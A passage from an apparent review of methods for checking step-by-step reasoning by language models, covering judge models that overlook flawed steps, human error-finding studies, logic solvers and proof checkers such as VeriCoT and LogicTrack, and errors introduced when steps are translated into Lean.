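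Taşaltı and colleagues argue that leniency cannot explain why two judges preferred the consistent wrong answer, since its reasoning contains more errors. That is a good reply to the claim that the judges checked the reasoning and forgave small slips. But the result for a single wrong number shows only that these judges miss or forgive isolated errors in long chains, not that they would miss an invalid inference on which the conclusion depends.

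The judges rejected many real solutions with correct answers. Qwen3.6 approved 61.6% of such solutions from older Qwen2.5 models, compared with 94.8% from newer models. With 64 attempts per question, CoT-Pass@k was therefore 19.7 points lower than Pass@k for the older models and 4.1 points lower for the newer ones. The audit does not establish how many of the rejected solutions were faulty.

### Do stronger judges have the same weakness?

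The audit did not include any company's best model. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested nine models, including GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, on 1,001 mathematics solutions with correct answers and deliberately flawed reasoning. They used four kinds of flaw:

- The question lacks a fact that the solution uses.
- The steps are in the wrong order.
- An essential step is missing.
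- The argument is circular or simply asserts the answer.

The models graded each solution from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as finding the flaw. This standard is generous, because a model could take off a mark for the wrong reason and still succeed. Even so, o1, a model from 2024, succeeded on only 25.2% of the flawed solutions, and GPT-5 on 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 83.4%.

The same models could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems. They also gave less than full marks to at least 97.4% of solutions with both bad reasoning and a wrong answer. When Sun and colleagues matched the wrong solutions more closely to the style of the originals, this rate ranged from 88.8% to 99.6% for five of the models.

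The models usually recognised circular arguments, but many had trouble with steps in the wrong order, and all did poorly when a step was missing. Their instructions included an example of a misordered solution and told them to penalise logical leaps. Still, a reader who can easily supply the missing step may reasonably give full marks.

Models can accept a flawed solution because its final answer is correct. In many cases, the judging model solved the problem first and then checked whether the answers matched. Sun and colleagues tested the influence of the answer by adding 1 to it and leaving the reasoning unchanged. Four openly available models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of the flawed solutions they had previously accepted, depending on the model. Process reward models also did poorly on the flawed solutions.

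Stronger judges therefore also have the weakness found in the audit, though it is milder in newer ones. This comparison is indirect, because Sun and colleagues did not test long chains with one wrong number in the middle.

### Judges that supply the missing premise

A judge can also accept a bad step by filling in the missing reasoning itself. In one of Sun and colleagues' problems, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution cites invented laws such as the "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and then asserts that there must be 20 trucks. GPT 6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting it with reasoning equivalent to t + 2t = 60, an equation that does not appear in the solution.

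Sun and colleagues count this as making excuses for a flaw. But the solution does include a correct check of the answer, that doubling 20 to get the number of cars "completes the set of 60". The judge overstated this check by treating it as a derivation.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, give a cleaner example from a benchmark of logic problems. One problem includes this rule:

Rule 5: Operational ∧ Dispensers → Controlled

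The symbol ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". A correct solution cites the rule and the two facts on the rule's left-hand side, then concludes "Controlled". Another solution cites only the two facts. Those facts alone don't imply the conclusion, so a program that checks formal proofs rejected the step, but the judge models accepted it.

Wu and colleagues call this a bias towards filling gaps. However, Rule 5 was part of the problem, so the conclusion follows from everything the solver was given. The judges were wrong only if their task was to decide whether the conclusion follows from the premises the step cites. Accepting the step would be correct under the opening section's definition of a verifier, which allows a step to use the problem and all earlier steps.

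Filling in a missing premise is riskier when that premise is unavailable or, as in the invalid argument about helium, false. A judge that recognizes the conclusion as true has little reason to check the premise it added.

Judges sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a valid step that combines several operations. In another solution to the same problem, the model had established that one of two things must be true and that either would rule out an infection, so it concluded that there was no infection. The proof checker accepted this step, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, acting as a judge, rejected it.

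Three judge models agreed with human annotators on 77% to 87% of steps overall, even though the models could see reference solutions. A system that translated the steps for a proof checker agreed on 98% to 99%. The annotators were four of the paper's authors. Wu and colleagues had generated the problems from formal rules, which makes the steps unusually easy to translate.

### Noticing an error and locating it

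In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) measured separately whether judges notice an error and whether they can locate it. They started with 450 solutions from PRM800K, typically 13 steps long, in which human labellers had marked every step as correct and useful. A language model then rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it looked plausible but no longer followed from the earlier steps. For example, it might change "add 19x" to "subtract 19x". The paper calls this a test of faithfulness, but it measures something closer to validity.

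Three judges from 2025 then read the complete solutions and named the faulty step, or reported that there was none. They also read the original versions. The last column combines the exact locations with the share of original solutions accepted, using ProcessBench's formula:

| Judge | Noticed an error | Named the right step | Flagged the original solution | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% | 50.6 |
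| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% | 53.1 |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% | 63.5 |

The judges reported an error in about nine out of ten altered solutions but named the right step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the original solutions, so the high detection rate partly reflects a general tendency to report errors. When they reported an error in an altered solution, the step they named was within two steps of the right one 76% to 81% of the time, and on average it was slightly too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that a judge may stop at the first step that looks suspicious.

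The judges raised fewer false alarms when they assessed one step at a time with only the earlier steps as context. GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged 11.4% of original steps and caught 82.7% of altered ones, while o4-mini wrongly flagged 10.4% and caught 92.0%. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% but wrongly flagged 29.6%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 10% per step, a judge would flag about three-quarters of error-free solutions with 13 steps if its mistakes were independent.

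These judges caught errors in the middle of a solution much more often than the judges in the audit of CoT-Pass@k. This is probably because the solutions were much shorter, each alteration changed the meaning of a whole step, and Mittal and Arike asked their judges to find an inconsistent step rather than to approve or reject the solution. Errors were also easier to catch in steps with many mathematical symbols. The altered steps that o4-mini missed contained a larger share of ordinary prose, which suggests that verbal arguments may be harder to check.

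In another test, Mittal and Arike deleted steps from the middle of the solutions and asked the judges to rate completeness from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps gone, the judges' average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, when shown which steps were missing, gave an average rating of 2.2. This reference rating is only a rough guide because it comes from a model rather than a person. Still, the judges' generous ratings are consistent with Sun and colleagues' finding that missing steps are the hardest flaw to notice.

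### Where an error starts and where it shows

A judge may name the wrong step because the consequences of an error are easier to see than the error itself. Suppose that a solution contains these steps:

1. A 20% discount on a £50 coat takes off £20.
2. The coat therefore costs £30.
3. So the customer pays 80% of the original price.

The mistake is in step 1, since 20% of £50 is £10. A verifier that misses it will find nothing wrong with step 2, which subtracts correctly. It may then flag step 3 as the first error, because £30 is only 60% of £50.

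A perfect verifier would avoid this problem by rejecting step 1 immediately. Wang and colleagues designed a method for imperfect verifiers. It checks whether each part of a solution follows from the earlier parts and whether it provides a sound basis for the next one. If the two checks disagree, a model divides that part into smaller steps and checks again. The method then lists up to five possible sources of the error and rewrites each in turn. If correcting a step removes the inconsistency, that step is more likely to be the source.

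The benefits on ProcessBench were small. Wang and colleagues tested the same four models with the method and with Graph of Verification, which checks a solution only from beginning to end. On the grade-school problems, F1 changed by −0.2 to +1.1 points. With Qwen2.5-72B, the share of errors located rose from 71.0% to 76.8%, but the share of error-free solutions accepted fell from 97.4% to 90.7%.

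The gains were larger on medical reasoning, where a wrong early diagnosis can lead to a series of statements that each sound sensible. The four models located 27–42% of the errors, up from 12–34%, but still failed to locate most of them. Every model also accepted fewer of the correct chains. DeepSeek-V3.2's acceptance rate, for example, fell from 59.1% to 48.9%. Looking back from the consequences helps a verifier find the source of an error, but it also gives the verifier more opportunities to flag a problem that isn't there.

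### How well do people find the errors?

Sun and colleagues also tested 195 adults in the United States, who each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They solved 80.8% of the problems and recognised 80.3% of the solutions in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. When the reasoning was flawed but the answer was correct, they recognised 74.5%. A correct answer misled people too, though much less than it misled most of the models. When a step was missing, people scored close to chance, and the models also did badly.

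People scored 74.5%, lower than Claude Fable 5's 83.4% but higher than most of the models. The comparison favours people because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones. But the participants were not mathematicians, and an expert would probably do better.

How a model presents its reasoning may also affect how easily people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six displays of reasoning, all produced by GPT-5, in an experiment with 50 participants recruited through announcements in university classes. The problems included arithmetic, questions that require combining several facts, and logic puzzles. The researchers kept only the 27 problems for which all six versions reached the right answer, so that participants would compare presentations and not answers.

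For nine of these problems, they inserted a single wrong calculation or false premise into some of the displays, which gave 42 faulty versions. Each participant saw all six displays of one such problem in random order, some with an error and some without. The participant had to name the faulty step, say there was no error, or say it was impossible to tell.

| Display | False alarms on correct versions | Errors located | Participants' overall favourite |
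|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| The most common of several chains, with the level of agreement | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

Plain step-by-step reasoning gave the best results on both measures. The most popular display, which separates the plan from its execution, was among the worst. Participants most often chose the series of smaller problems as the best display for locating errors. They did locate 90.5% of the errors in it, but they also raised the most false alarms there.

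The experiment was small. Each participant judged each display only once in this part of the study, so if about half of them saw a given display without an error, the difference between false alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% amounts to about three people. The tests also differed between displays. In the questions that require combining facts, the researchers inserted errors only into the series of smaller problems and the template, so the 95.5% for plain reasoning comes entirely from arithmetic and logic puzzles.

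Participants also rated how much they would rely on each display when making a decision. Plain reasoning had the highest average, at 4.04 out of 5, followed by the plan at 3.88, although participants had located only 57.1% of the errors in the plan. They often disagreed about which step mattered most, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.11 and 0.37 depending on the display. All the chains were short, averaging fewer than four steps, so even the best result is weak evidence of how well people would check an argument many pages long.

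## Can a logic solver or proof checker verify the steps?

A logic solver or proof checker can verify that a formal conclusion follows from formal premises. It uses only the formulas it receives, so it won't accept a bad step because it recognises the conclusion as true or supplies a missing premise itself, as judge models sometimes do. However, a language model usually has to translate the explanation into formulas first. This automatic translation is called *autoformalisation*.

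### Solvers and proof assistants

A *solver* takes a list of formulas and searches for a situation in which all of them are true. If x is a whole number, the solver reports that x > 3 and x < 5 are *satisfiable* together and returns x = 4. It reports that x > 3 and x < 4 are *unsatisfiable* together. It may also report "unknown", because no program can settle every question in first-order logic (the standard logic of "every", "some", "and", "or", "not" and "if") and some searches take too long.

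A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, checks a proof that a person or a model has written in a formal language, and accepts it only if every part follows the rules of logic. Proof assistants can handle more advanced mathematics than solvers, but their failures are less informative. A solver's counterexample shows that the conclusion does not follow, whereas Lean may reject a bad proof of a true statement. The tools overlap, since Lean also has commands, called *tactics*, that can find short proofs automatically.

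### Testing a step by denying its conclusion

Testing a step with a solver takes three stages:

1. Translate the premises and the conclusion into formulas.
2. Replace the conclusion with its negation.
3. Ask the solver whether the premises and the negated conclusion can all be true together.

A logic solver can check a step by testing whether the premises can all be true while the conclusion is false. If this is impossible, the step is valid. If it is possible, the step is invalid, and the situation the solver returns is a counterexample. If the solver returns "unknown", the step remains undecided.

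In the argument about helium, let N(x) mean "x is a noble gas", let C(x) mean "x is colourless", and let h stand for helium. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and ¬ means "not". To test the invalid version, the solver receives the two premises and the denial of the conclusion:

∀x (N(x) → C(x))

C(h)

¬N(h)

All three formulas can be true at once. The simplest counterexample is a world that contains only h, which is colourless and not a noble gas. The rule in the first line holds there because that world has no noble gases. Real helium is a noble gas, so the conclusion is true, but the solver has no information about h beyond these formulas and still finds the argument invalid.

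The valid version has N(h) as its second premise and C(h) as its conclusion:

∀x (N(x) → C(x))

N(h)

¬C(h)

The first two formulas imply C(h), which contradicts the third. The solver reports "unsatisfiable", so the step is valid.

If the premises contradict each other, this test passes any step drawn from them. No situation makes all the premises true, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable" whatever the conclusion is. A careful system therefore checks separately that the premises can all be true together.

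### Finding the unstated premises

Explanations in ordinary language rarely state every premise, so a strict test would reject most of them. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that looks for the premises a step needs. In its example, a child qualifies for benefits if they are under 21 and live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies in 2023.

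| Step in the chain of thought | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Where it finds the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | The same statement | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | A person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year. | Common knowledge |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | A child who is under 21 and lives with a parent qualifies. | The source document |
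| Charlie qualifies. | None | – |

In VeriCoT, a language model writes a formula for each step, reusing the vocabulary of earlier steps where it can. The solver Z3 then tests whether the statements accepted so far contradict the formula or entail it. If they do neither, the model proposes premises from the question, the document or common knowledge. VeriCoT discards any premise that contradicts the accepted statements and tests the step again with the remaining premises. A judge model can also assess whether the source supports a premise or whether a common-knowledge premise is acceptable.

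VeriCoT reports three kinds of failure:

- **Contradiction.** The accepted statements imply that the step is false. A biomedical chain claimed that certain channels in cell membranes admit large drug molecules, after an earlier step had limited them to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons. VeriCoT added the premise that all such drug molecules are heavier than that, and the solver found the conflict.
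- **Ungrounded.** The model cannot find premises that entail the step. In a logic puzzle, a chain asserted that the mouse eats the tiger and that "no other eating relationships exist". The puzzle did not support the second claim.
- **Untranslatable.** The formal language cannot express the step, or the model repeatedly makes errors in writing it. One legal chain mentioned that there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's logic has no way to express "might".

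The first two kinds are easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step had claimed that Charlie was at most 15. But the premise in the table implies only that he is at most 18, which allows him to be 15 or younger. By their own definitions, the step would be ungrounded. A contradiction would require another premise, such as that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

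An answer can also be correct when a step fails the check. The chain about the mouse still derived its answer correctly, without using the claim about other eating relationships. After receiving the error report, the model removed the claim and the chain passed.

Adding premises can also make an invalid step pass. The premises about colour neither entail nor contradict the claim that helium is a noble gas, so VeriCoT would prompt the model for more premises. If the model added "only noble gases are colourless", the judge could reject it as false. But if the model added "helium is a noble gas" as common knowledge, the step would pass because that premise is true. The list of premises would at least show readers that the conclusion rested on that fact and not on colour.

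### How much does a pass reveal?

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles from ProofWriter, tax-law questions from SARA and biomedical questions from BioASQ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the chains and carried out the translation. The last column follows from the paper's other figures:

| Questions | Chains with correct answers | Chains that passed | Correct answers among passes | Correct answers among failures |
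|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| Tax law | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |
| Biomedicine | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |

Passing VeriCoT's check is good evidence of a correct answer on the logic puzzles, which a program generated from explicit facts and rules. On the biomedical questions, a chain that fails is almost as likely to reach the right answer as one that passes. In tax law, two-thirds of all the chains reached the right answer but failed the check. Some of these may have contained bad reasoning, and others may have been sound arguments that VeriCoT could not translate or support, but the experiment did not compare VeriCoT's verdicts with human labels for the steps.

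The search for premises accounts for most of the passes. Without it, between 0.6% and 3.3% of chains passed. With two other approaches, one that repeatedly revises its formal translation and one that translates each step directly, at most 14.8% of chains passed on any of the three sets.

When the model revised its failed chains using VeriCoT's error reports, the pass rates rose to 60.1%, 25.2% and 33.4%, but the accuracy of the answers barely changed. It fell by 1.7 percentage points on the puzzles and rose by 1.4 in tax law and 0.6 in biomedicine. In the legal example, the model deleted the sentence that VeriCoT could not translate.

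### Checking a step before the next one

VeriCoT waits until the chain is complete, by which time an early error may have affected everything after it. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, check each step before the model writes the next. The model has to list the step's premises, any background assumption, such as "a father is a parent", and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini translates these into formulas, and Z3 tests them by denying the conclusion. The step's score combines two parts:

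score = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × validity

The weight λ is between 0 and 1. Grounding is 1 if the premises come from the problem, the background assumptions are acceptable, and the premises and assumptions are all consistent. Otherwise it is 0. Validity is 1 if the premises entail the conclusion. It is 0 if they entail the opposite or if the translation remains unreadable after several attempts. An undecided step gets partial credit, α, because it may be correct but too hard for the solver.

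The model continues if the score is at least 0.8 and the average so far is at least 0.5. Otherwise, it receives the error report and rewrites the step. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack accepts the highest-scoring version so the chain can continue, which means a finished chain can contain steps that never met both thresholds.

The partial credit could also let invalid steps pass. The premises about colour don't entail that helium is a noble gas or that it isn't, so the invalid argument would count as undecided under these definitions. With λ at 0.5 and a full score for grounding, the argument would pass if α were at least 0.6.

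Hu and colleagues compared LogicTrack with ordinary chains of thought on eight sets of questions, covering subjects that included logic, science and tax law, using seven mostly small models. With LogicTrack, the share of questions with both a correct answer and a fully verified chain rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across the models, but the share with a correct answer rose by only 2.9. The first increase comes partly from the design, because LogicTrack has the model generate new steps until one passes the same kind of check that later measures success. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's share of verified steps fell on three of the eight sets.

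A test on the tax-law questions tried the two parts of the score separately and together. With GPT-4o-mini, the grounding check alone raised accuracy by 10.7 points and the validity check alone raised it by 12.9 points. Using both gave no further gain in accuracy. The validity check increased the share of steps that the solver could verify much more than the grounding check did, so similar gains in accuracy can come with very different gains in verifiable steps.

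### Solver feedback as part of the reasoning

*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the reasoning model itself uses the solver. The model writes reasoning in ordinary language, then writes code to test it. An interpreter runs the code and adds the output to the chain, and the model continues from there.

One of their examples has three facts: Alice scored higher than Bob, Charlie scored lower than Alice, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. A chain of reasoning in ordinary language ended with the conclusion that Diana scored higher than Bob. But if Alice scored 4, Bob 3, Diana 2 and Charlie 1, all three facts hold and Diana scored lower than Bob. A solver can return such a counterexample immediately, before the model builds on the mistake.

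Before training their models, Cao and colleagues ran formal checks on existing chains of thought. The checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with correct answers and 52.4% in chains with wrong ones. A mistranslation can make a sound step fail, so these figures are not rates of bad reasoning. They are also percentages of steps, so they are not comparable with the rates of flawed solutions in earlier sections.

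The trained model with 7 billion parameters averaged 51.9 on six tests of logic, mathematics and general reasoning. The 10.4% improvement reported in the paper is relative to a model that averaged 47.0. The strongest competitor was SimpleTIR, a mathematics model that runs code while it reasons, which averaged 49.4, or 2.5 points less than the trained model. SimpleTIR scored much higher on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition (41.0 against 20.8) but lower on both tests of logic. The larger trained model, with 14 billion parameters, averaged 58.6, compared with 51.3 for its best competitor.

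The smaller model averaged only 37.0 when trained on the same problems without code and formal checks. The difference is large, but the code also performs ordinary calculations, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of checking inferences. In an early version, the model had to label each part of its reasoning "proved" or "disproved". It then used the solver to confirm sums it could have calculated directly, and it did worse at mathematics. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement, so the final system chooses what to check and does not verify every step.

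### Consistency is weaker than validity

Some checkers test only whether a new claim is compatible with earlier ones. If K is the set of accepted claims and q is the new one, the two tests are:

- **Validity:** K and ¬q cannot all be true.
- **Consistency:** K and q can all be true.

If K is consistent, every claim that follows from K is also consistent with K, but many claims are consistent with K without following from it. For example, the claim that helium is a noble gas is consistent with the premises about colour but does not follow from them.

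*SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the consistency test to puzzles in which each person has, for example, a different pet and a house of a different colour. A language model makes one claim at a time, such as "Alice, pet, cat", and the checker keeps a table of the remaining possibilities. If it accepts this claim, it removes "cat" from everyone else's options and fills in any cell that has only one option left. If a claim would leave a cell with no options, the checker rejects it and reports the conflict.

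The checker tracks the claims but not the puzzle's clues. In one puzzle, a clue places Bob in the blue house. If the model began by placing him in the red house, the checker would accept the claim because nothing in the table would rule it out. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that fabricated claims can pass this way.

A second version of the system also gives hints. After each claim, it names an undecided cell with the fewest options left. These are the numbers of puzzles that Claude Haiku, a small model, solved:

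| Method | 14 puzzles by the researchers | 35 puzzles from ZebraLogicBench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 0 | 0 |
| Checker | 12 | 28 |
| Checker and hints | 14 | 34 |

Logic-LM, which translates a whole puzzle into a solver program in one step, solved none of the 14 puzzles. On simpler tasks, the checker had no advantage over chain of thought. On 35 algebra questions, the checker scored 66% alone and 89% with hints, and chain of thought also scored 89%.

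The hints seem to matter more than the verification. In three runs on six puzzles, Haiku solved every puzzle when it got hints but no reports of contradictions, and 72% when it got reports but no hints. It failed because it got stuck in loops, not because it contradicted itself. Some hints may also have given away answers. In the paper's abridged example, a hint gives the cat as Alice's only possible pet, although none of the claims shown before it are about pets. Omitted turns might explain this.

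The zero scores for chain of thought also need caution. When Usmanova and colleagues ran the comparison with the larger Claude Sonnet, all its baseline scores were zero because the program that read the answers missed those in Sonnet's longer format. They attribute Haiku's failures to mistakes in reasoning instead. SymStep avoids this problem because its answers come directly from the table.

### Calculations for the computer, deductions for a judge

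*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) formalises only the parts of a reasoning chain that are easy to formalise. It translates the chain into steps of different types. A program runs the calculations and compares the results with those in the chain. It also checks that each step cites only earlier statements, and that the chain meets any constraint that can be written as a formula, such as a rule that a robot must not enter a certain square. A judge model assesses the deductions. It is given only the premises, the claim and the name of the rule that connects them.

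A model first extracts the facts and constraints from the question without seeing the answer, to keep the translator from distorting the problem to fit a mistaken chain of reasoning. If any check fails, the original model receives a report and tries again, up to five times.

The tests covered 30 problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, 300 tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, and stories from which the model must infer family relationships. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking wrote the chains and did all the checking. In Chain-of-Verification, the model asks and answers its own checking questions. Natural Program is Ling and colleagues' format for making premises explicit.

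| Method | Mathematics | Robot planning | Family relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Natural Program | 83.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

VeryTrace solved only one more mathematics problem than Chain-of-Verification, but its gain in planning was substantial. It did no better than Chain-of-Verification on family relationship problems, which require little calculation. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the mechanical checks with a judge model, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 83.3% in mathematics and from 82% to 77% on the largest planning tasks, but rose from 98% to 99% on the smallest planning tasks.

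VeryTrace checked grade-school math solutions from ProcessBench, accepting 9.7% of the faulty ones and rejecting 11.4% of the correct ones. These rates are for its verdicts on whole solutions, so it did not have to identify the faulty step.

VeryTrace uses a judge model to decide whether a deduction follows, so it cannot formally guarantee the step that matters in the argument about helium. The argument fits none of the specific rules in VeryTrace's library, and this could alert the judge to a problem. But the library also has a general category, "direct deduction", for steps that fit no other rule, and the judge could accept the argument under it because it recognises the conclusion.

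### Training models to write checkable steps

Translation is easier if the model writes its reasoning in a suitable form to begin with. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, call their training method PRoSFI. Alongside each explanation in ordinary language, the model writes a record with four fields. For the valid argument about helium, it might look like this:

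- **Identifier:** step 1
- **Dependencies:** premise 1, premise 2
- **Rule:** if A then B; A; therefore B
- **Conclusion:** C(h)

The model does not have to write a proof. A prover tests whether the listed dependencies entail the conclusion, and each step may have at most four of them, which keeps the test easy. The model then receives a reward:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, and every step passes | 1.0 |
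| Correct answer, but some step fails | 0.3 |
| Wrong answer in the correct format | 0.1 |
| Anything else | 0 |

This makes the solver's result part of the training signal. Cao and colleagues reward only the format and the final answer, so their model gets no direct reward for steps that pass.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 artificial logic problems. One comparison model received rewards only for its answers and format, and another had to write complete proofs in Lean. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, assessed whether the reasoning was sound. The table gives the percentage of solutions with correct answers, and the percentage with both a correct answer and sound reasoning:

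| Training | Hard problems: correct | Hard problems: correct and sound | Extra-hard problems: correct | Extra-hard problems: correct and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3 | 22.0 | 87.0 | 11.9 |
| Lean proofs | 92.3 | 33.1 | 83.2 | 10.5 |
| PRoSFI | 93.0 | 76.1 | 91.9 | 56.1 |

All three methods produced similar accuracy on the hard problems, but PRoSFI produced far more sound reasoning. The result also held on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In puzzles with eight characters, the share of correct and sound solutions rose from 47.9% to 80.9%. Few of the Lean proofs passed the checker, and those that did often consisted of a single tactic that was barely related to the written explanation.

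The judge's assessments may contain errors, although only a strong bias would produce a gap this large. A more basic limitation is that the prover checks the records, not the explanations, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the records may omit part of the reasoning. The problems they used also came with premises already in formal language, which removes much of the work that VeriCoT has to do.

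Other researchers have trained models to imitate verified chains. Hu and colleagues trained three models on about 6,000 chains from LogicTrack, many of which included a bad step, a special marker and then the corrected step. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose to 68.1% after this training, compared with 56.8% when it used LogicTrack directly, with the solver still in use. But using LogicTrack directly produced more verifiable steps. When Hu and colleagues weighted each correct answer by the share of its steps that passed, LogicTrack scored 47.2% and the trained model scored 39.2%.

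### What the guarantee covers

When a solver confirms a step, it establishes that the formal conclusion follows from the formal premises. Readers have to trust only the solver, not a model's judgement, and the result holds however unfamiliar the subject is. The solver does not check whether the premises are true. It would pass the earlier argument that helium is a metal, and catching the false premise requires a source, a judge model or a person. In VeriCoT's tests, a judge model found 84% to 93% of the common-knowledge premises acceptable, depending on the subject, so the remaining 7% to 16% could support a bad conclusion.

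The guarantee does not cover the translation either, as Feng and colleagues point out. In their puzzle about the mouse, one step reads, in essence, "the tiger visits the mouse, and anything that visits the mouse makes it big, so the mouse is big". VeriCoT translated the whole sentence as a single conditional: if the tiger visits the mouse, and if any visitor makes the mouse big, then the mouse is big. That formula is true in every possible situation, even if the tiger never visits, so the solver correctly accepted it without testing whether the mouse is big.

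## What goes wrong when a step is translated into formal language?

A faulty translation can make a solver or proof checker pass a bad step or reject a good one. *Semantic drift* is any change of meaning between a step and its formal version. It includes *error induction*, in which a valid step becomes a false formal statement, and *silent correction*, in which an invalid step becomes a provable one.

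Suppose a translator takes the invalid argument about helium and writes its first premise, "every noble gas is colourless", backwards:

∀x (C(x) → N(x))

C(h)

Therefore N(h)

The first line now means "everything colourless is a noble gas". The conclusion follows, so a solver will report that the step is valid. But this claim is false and does not appear in the explanation.

The same reversal would also make the valid version of the argument invalid. If helium is a noble gas and everything colourless is a noble gas, it does not follow that helium is colourless, so the solver would reject a good step, which is called error induction.

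Drift can also leave the verdict unchanged. If a translator reduced the valid argument to "if helium is colourless, then helium is colourless", the solver would pass it, which is the right verdict on the original, but would not have tested the original inference. *The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) makes the general point that a formal statement can be well formed and provable but still express a different theorem from the one intended.

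### How FaithformBench tests translators

These faults are hard to measure directly because someone has to decide whether each formula means the same as the original sentence. FaithformBench, a benchmark from August 2026, avoids that judgment by giving translators steps known to be valid or invalid and checking whether the formal versions can be proved.

The researchers began with 1,179 solutions from ProcessBench that human experts had found error-free. GPT-5.2 divided the solutions into statements and identified the earlier statements each one depended on. The researchers removed statements that only introduced notation or assigned values, which left 12,784 steps. GPT-5.2 then made a second version of each step, with a small, plausible change meant to make it invalid.

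Eight systems translated both versions into Lean. Four were specialised translators with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Goedel, StepFun, Kimina and Herald. The others were much larger general models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus. A separate model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, tried to prove each formal statement and also its negation. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | If the original step was valid | If the altered step was invalid |
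|---|---|---|
| The prover proves the statement | Validity preserved | Silent correction |
| The prover proves the negation | Error induction | Invalidity preserved |
| The translator produces no usable Lean statement | Translation failure | Translation failure |
| The prover can settle neither | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

The test depends on the altered steps being wrong. On average, three judge models considered 97.8% of the alterations effective. Human annotators checked 219 alterations and agreed with GPT-5.2's assessment in 95.9% of cases. Removing the alterations that the judges considered ineffective changed no main result by more than 0.01.

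The judges were told to count an alteration as ineffective if bad reasoning still led to a correct statement. Nearly all the altered steps therefore make a false claim, and most are calculations. The results are weaker evidence about arguments like the one about helium, which has a true conclusion.

### The best specialised translator made the most repairs

Among the specialised systems, Goedel was best at preserving valid steps, with the lowest rate of error induction on all four problem sets. It was also the only one to fail on fewer than 10% of translations in each of the three harder sets. But it had the highest rate of silent correction, especially on the harder sets. On grade-school problems, all four specialised systems repaired many invalid steps.

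Goedel still ranked first among the four on a combined score for error induction, silent correction and translation failure, because it made few of the other mistakes. StepFun came second and Kimina a distant third. Herald, which most often failed to produce a usable translation, came last.

All four general models made silent corrections less often than the specialised ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also had better combined scores than Goedel on every set. Claude's translations of valid steps were provable most often, and Gemini's translations of altered steps were refutable most often.

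The researchers attribute Goedel's repairs to its training. Developers train specialised translators to produce provable Lean statements, usually from correct mathematics, so correcting a slip in the source is harmless or even useful during training. A translator trained this way may therefore write a true theorem when the input is false, and one that is better at mathematics is more likely to find the right correction.

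Part of the pattern may arise because the rates include failed and unsettled translations in the total, so a weak translator has fewer chances to repair a step. This cannot explain the general models' results, because they rarely failed and still made fewer repairs. Their prompt may have helped, since it told them not to correct mathematical errors and included the false sum 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365 as an example to translate exactly. The experiment does not separate the effect of this instruction from the effects of size and training.

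The researchers repeated the test of the specialised systems with cruder alterations. Instead of asking a model to rewrite a step, a program changed a number, swapped an operator or inserted "not". The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of altered steps that became provable:

| Translator | Grade-school problems | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel | +2.0 | +10.8 | +10.8 | +8.8 |
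| StepFun | +2.0 | +5.0 | +3.3 | +3.6 |
| Kimina | +1.7 | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.3 |
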